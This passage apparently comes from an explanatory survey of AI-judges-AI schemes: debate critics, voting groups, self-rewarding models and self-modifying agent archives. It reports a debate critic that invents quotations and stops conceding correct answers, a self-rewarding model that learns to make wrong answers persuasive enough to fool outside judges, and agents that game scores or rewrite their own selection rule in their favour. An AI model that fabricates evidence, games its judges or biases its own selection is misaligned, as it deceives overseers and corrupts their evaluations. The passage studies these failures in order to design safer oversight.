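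Training rewarded the critic directly for lowering the judge's opinion of another participant. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. This supports the earlier argument that a model will learn to mark rivals down if training rewards this, whatever its instructions.

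Debate therefore depends on a judge that can withstand unfair attacks. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate because its long arguments persuaded the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left less room to explain subtle errors. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable but did not help the standard judge. All of these problems have answers that can be checked, and it is unclear whether the method works as well for matters of opinion.

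An impartial rule would have prevented the unfair attacks by removing the critic's reward for a low verdict, but it would also have removed the critic's incentive to look for real errors. If a developer keeps the reward, the judge has to verify the critic's claims, which is easier when the claim is about arithmetic than when it is about style.

### Groups that exchange answers and vote

Researchers also use "debate" for a process with no separate judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and settle the result by majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether it matters that each model is told which answer is its own.

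Five copies of one model answered each question, and each copy then saw its own answer and that of one peer. Conformity is how often a copy adopted the peer's answer when the two differed, and obstinacy is how often it kept its own. Because the peers were identical, neither answer was better on average, so an unbiased copy should do each equally often. The identity bias coefficient is

(conformity − obstinacy, with labels) − (conformity − obstinacy, without labels).

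In these results for Qwen2.5-32B on medical exam questions, a positive figure means the labels made copies defer to their peers, and a negative figure means the labels made them stick to their own answers.

| | Conformity | Obstinacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shown | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Labels removed | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.024 |

The coefficient here is 0.584, so the labels accounted for nearly all of the deference. Across five models and four sets of questions, 18 of the 20 coefficients were positive, and both negative ones came from Mistral 7B.

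This seems to conflict with the finding by Chae and colleagues that judges rate work higher when it is labeled as their own. But rating finished work is a different task from reconsidering an answer, and a model may treat a peer's disagreement as a sign that it has made a mistake. Most of the models that Choi and colleagues tested were also older and smaller. Whatever the explanation, a model that favors its own work as a judge may not favor its own answers as a debater.

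Removing labels also makes copies less likely to adopt a peer's correct answer. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which copies abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate of the opposite switch fell by 14.9%. Identical copies have, on average, equally many opportunities for each switch. Removing labels therefore improves accuracy if harmful switches were originally at least about a quarter as frequent as helpful ones (0.149/0.643 ≈ 0.23).

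The final vote isn't impartial even with anonymity, because each copy's vote still counts toward its own answer. This is harmless if the developer only wants the answer. But if the developer also rewards the copies whose answer wins, each copy gains by joining the likely majority, whether or not that majority is right.

### Models that reward their own answers

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, which judge their own answers and use those judgments as the reward for further training. The developer doesn't need human labels or correct answers, but the method works only if the model judges quality well.

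Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school math problems from GSM8K. In each round, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct ones. Training then made the model more likely to give answers like those it had accepted and less likely to give answers like those it had rejected. Zhou checked the results against the correct answers to 1,319 questions not used in training. To keep the model's accuracy low, Zhou required an answer format that suppressed reasoning.

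After two rounds, the model approved 93.8% of its answers, up from 71.6%, but its accuracy was still about 20%. The gap between approval and accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected.

The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, so it can reach about 80 percentage points when only a fifth of the answers are right. When the model could reason at length, it started with an accuracy of about 84% on a related test, and the gap was only 8.6 points. Self-judgment is therefore riskiest on questions that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where it has the most to learn.

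Training had made the answers more persuasive, and judges that took no part in it accepted more of the wrong ones too.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original model | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one of three training runs. Unanimous acceptance after training averaged 65% across all three, higher than in this run. Training the model to satisfy all three judges made the problem worse because the model learned to fool them together. An impartial rule wouldn't correct this, since the outside judges had nothing to gain from accepting wrong answers.

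A judge told to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the same model had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, and Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems when it could reason.

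Zhou then used this kind of independent check as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem before it saw the candidate's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented false rewards, but the model's accuracy at math barely changed. The check also requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that is easy to match. When models judged code, committing to a solution first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one, with 1.7 billion parameters, less reliable.

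### Why one lineage can't select its own successor

A group-impartial rule prevents the members of a lineage from changing any member's chance of being selected, even by coordinating their votes. If all the candidates and judges belong to one lineage, their votes therefore can't affect the result. Unlike the limit for two lineages, this one applies even if the organizer can choose not to select anyone.

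The developer must therefore rely on tests, outside judges or people to choose the next version. A model can still criticize and revise its own draft, as long as it doesn't decide whether the result qualifies. In a comparison by Zhou, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and left the gap between approval and accuracy almost unchanged.

Outside judges are less reliable than tests. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from prompts whose answers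 were all good or all bad.

GPT-5 also gave two answers the same score about two thirds of the time. When Landesberg asked it to choose directly between two answers, it achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, compared with 21.1% when it scored each answer separately. The benefit was less consistent for sets of four answers. A developer who relies on an outside judge should therefore test it on the exact choice it will make.

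A common compromise is to let an earlier version of a model judge the next one, which Kenton and colleagues consider a natural way for AI development to proceed. If the earlier version is no longer being trained and isn't a candidate, its verdicts bring it no reward. A strictly group-impartial rule would still exclude its verdicts, because both versions belong to the same lineage. The developer may accept the earlier version as a judge anyway, but that version is likely to share some of its successor's preferences and mistakes.

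### Populations of self-modifying agents

Some systems produce many variants of a program and build on the better ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The system selects agents to rewrite their own code and tests each new agent on programming tasks. It adds every agent that can still edit code to an archive and draws the next parents from there. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original.

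The agents don't vote on one another. Test scores and the number of working offspring determine each agent's chance of becoming a parent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a successor that gives each agent the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1/(1 + working children),

where the midpoint is the average of the three highest scores. An agent's chance is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the top three scores are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. If the best agent already has four working children, its weight is about 0.12. The third-best, if it has none, has a weight of about 0.38, which makes it three times as likely to be chosen. This keeps the system from relying too heavily on one successful agent.

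Since no agent judges another, there are no votes to distort. An agent can still affect its own chance of selection, because producing broken children keeps its weight in the formula high. But an agent that does this leaves no working descendants, so evolution selects against the habit. Agents might instead exploit weaknesses in the tests. *Hyperagents* keeps the final test tasks hidden from the agents, but acknowledges that this doesn't stop them from gaming the scores used during evolution.

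In most of the *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents couldn't change how the system selected parents. In one exploratory test, the newest agent could rewrite the selection rule, which initially chose parents at random. The best agents then scored 0.491 on average across two kinds of task, compared with 0.428 with random selection and 0.532 with the researchers' formula. With only five runs of each version, the differences were not statistically significant.

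This test comes close to letting a candidate choose the winner, because the agent that writes the rule is in the archive. One of the resulting rules gave recent agents a bonus. The bonus is reasonable because new variants need to be tested, but it also favors the agent that applies the rule. Excluding that agent from the current draw would make the selection impartial, but not group-impartial, because every other agent in the archive is related to it.

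Developers may use an AI judge for tasks that a program can't test. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 nano write and revise solutions while GPT-4o judged them against a checklist. In each round, the better half of the solutions became parents for the next. On a set of software projects, the resulting solutions met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the strongest alternative. The judge wasn't a candidate, so its judgments couldn't help it win. However, both models came from OpenAI, and on some of the other tasks the judge also gave the final score, so part of the improvement there may reflect what GPT-4o tends to score highly.

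A developer could also split the variants into branches, each descended from a different early variant, and let them judge only variants from other branches. If each branch counts as a separate lineage, the lineage split makes this arrangement group-impartial. The developer needs at least three branches, because with two the votes can't determine which branch should win. The developer also has to exclude the common ancestors, which are related to every branch, and fix the branches before voting starts.

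Such a split would stop an agent from helping its closest relatives but would do little about shared mistakes. All agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine use the same underlying language model during a test, so judges from different branches are likely to accept the same wrong answers. Even judges from different companies accepted most of the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment. Successful branches also tend to dominate. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a single agent gave rise to a large share of the later improvements. A split by branch would leave weaker agents to judge that agent's descendants.
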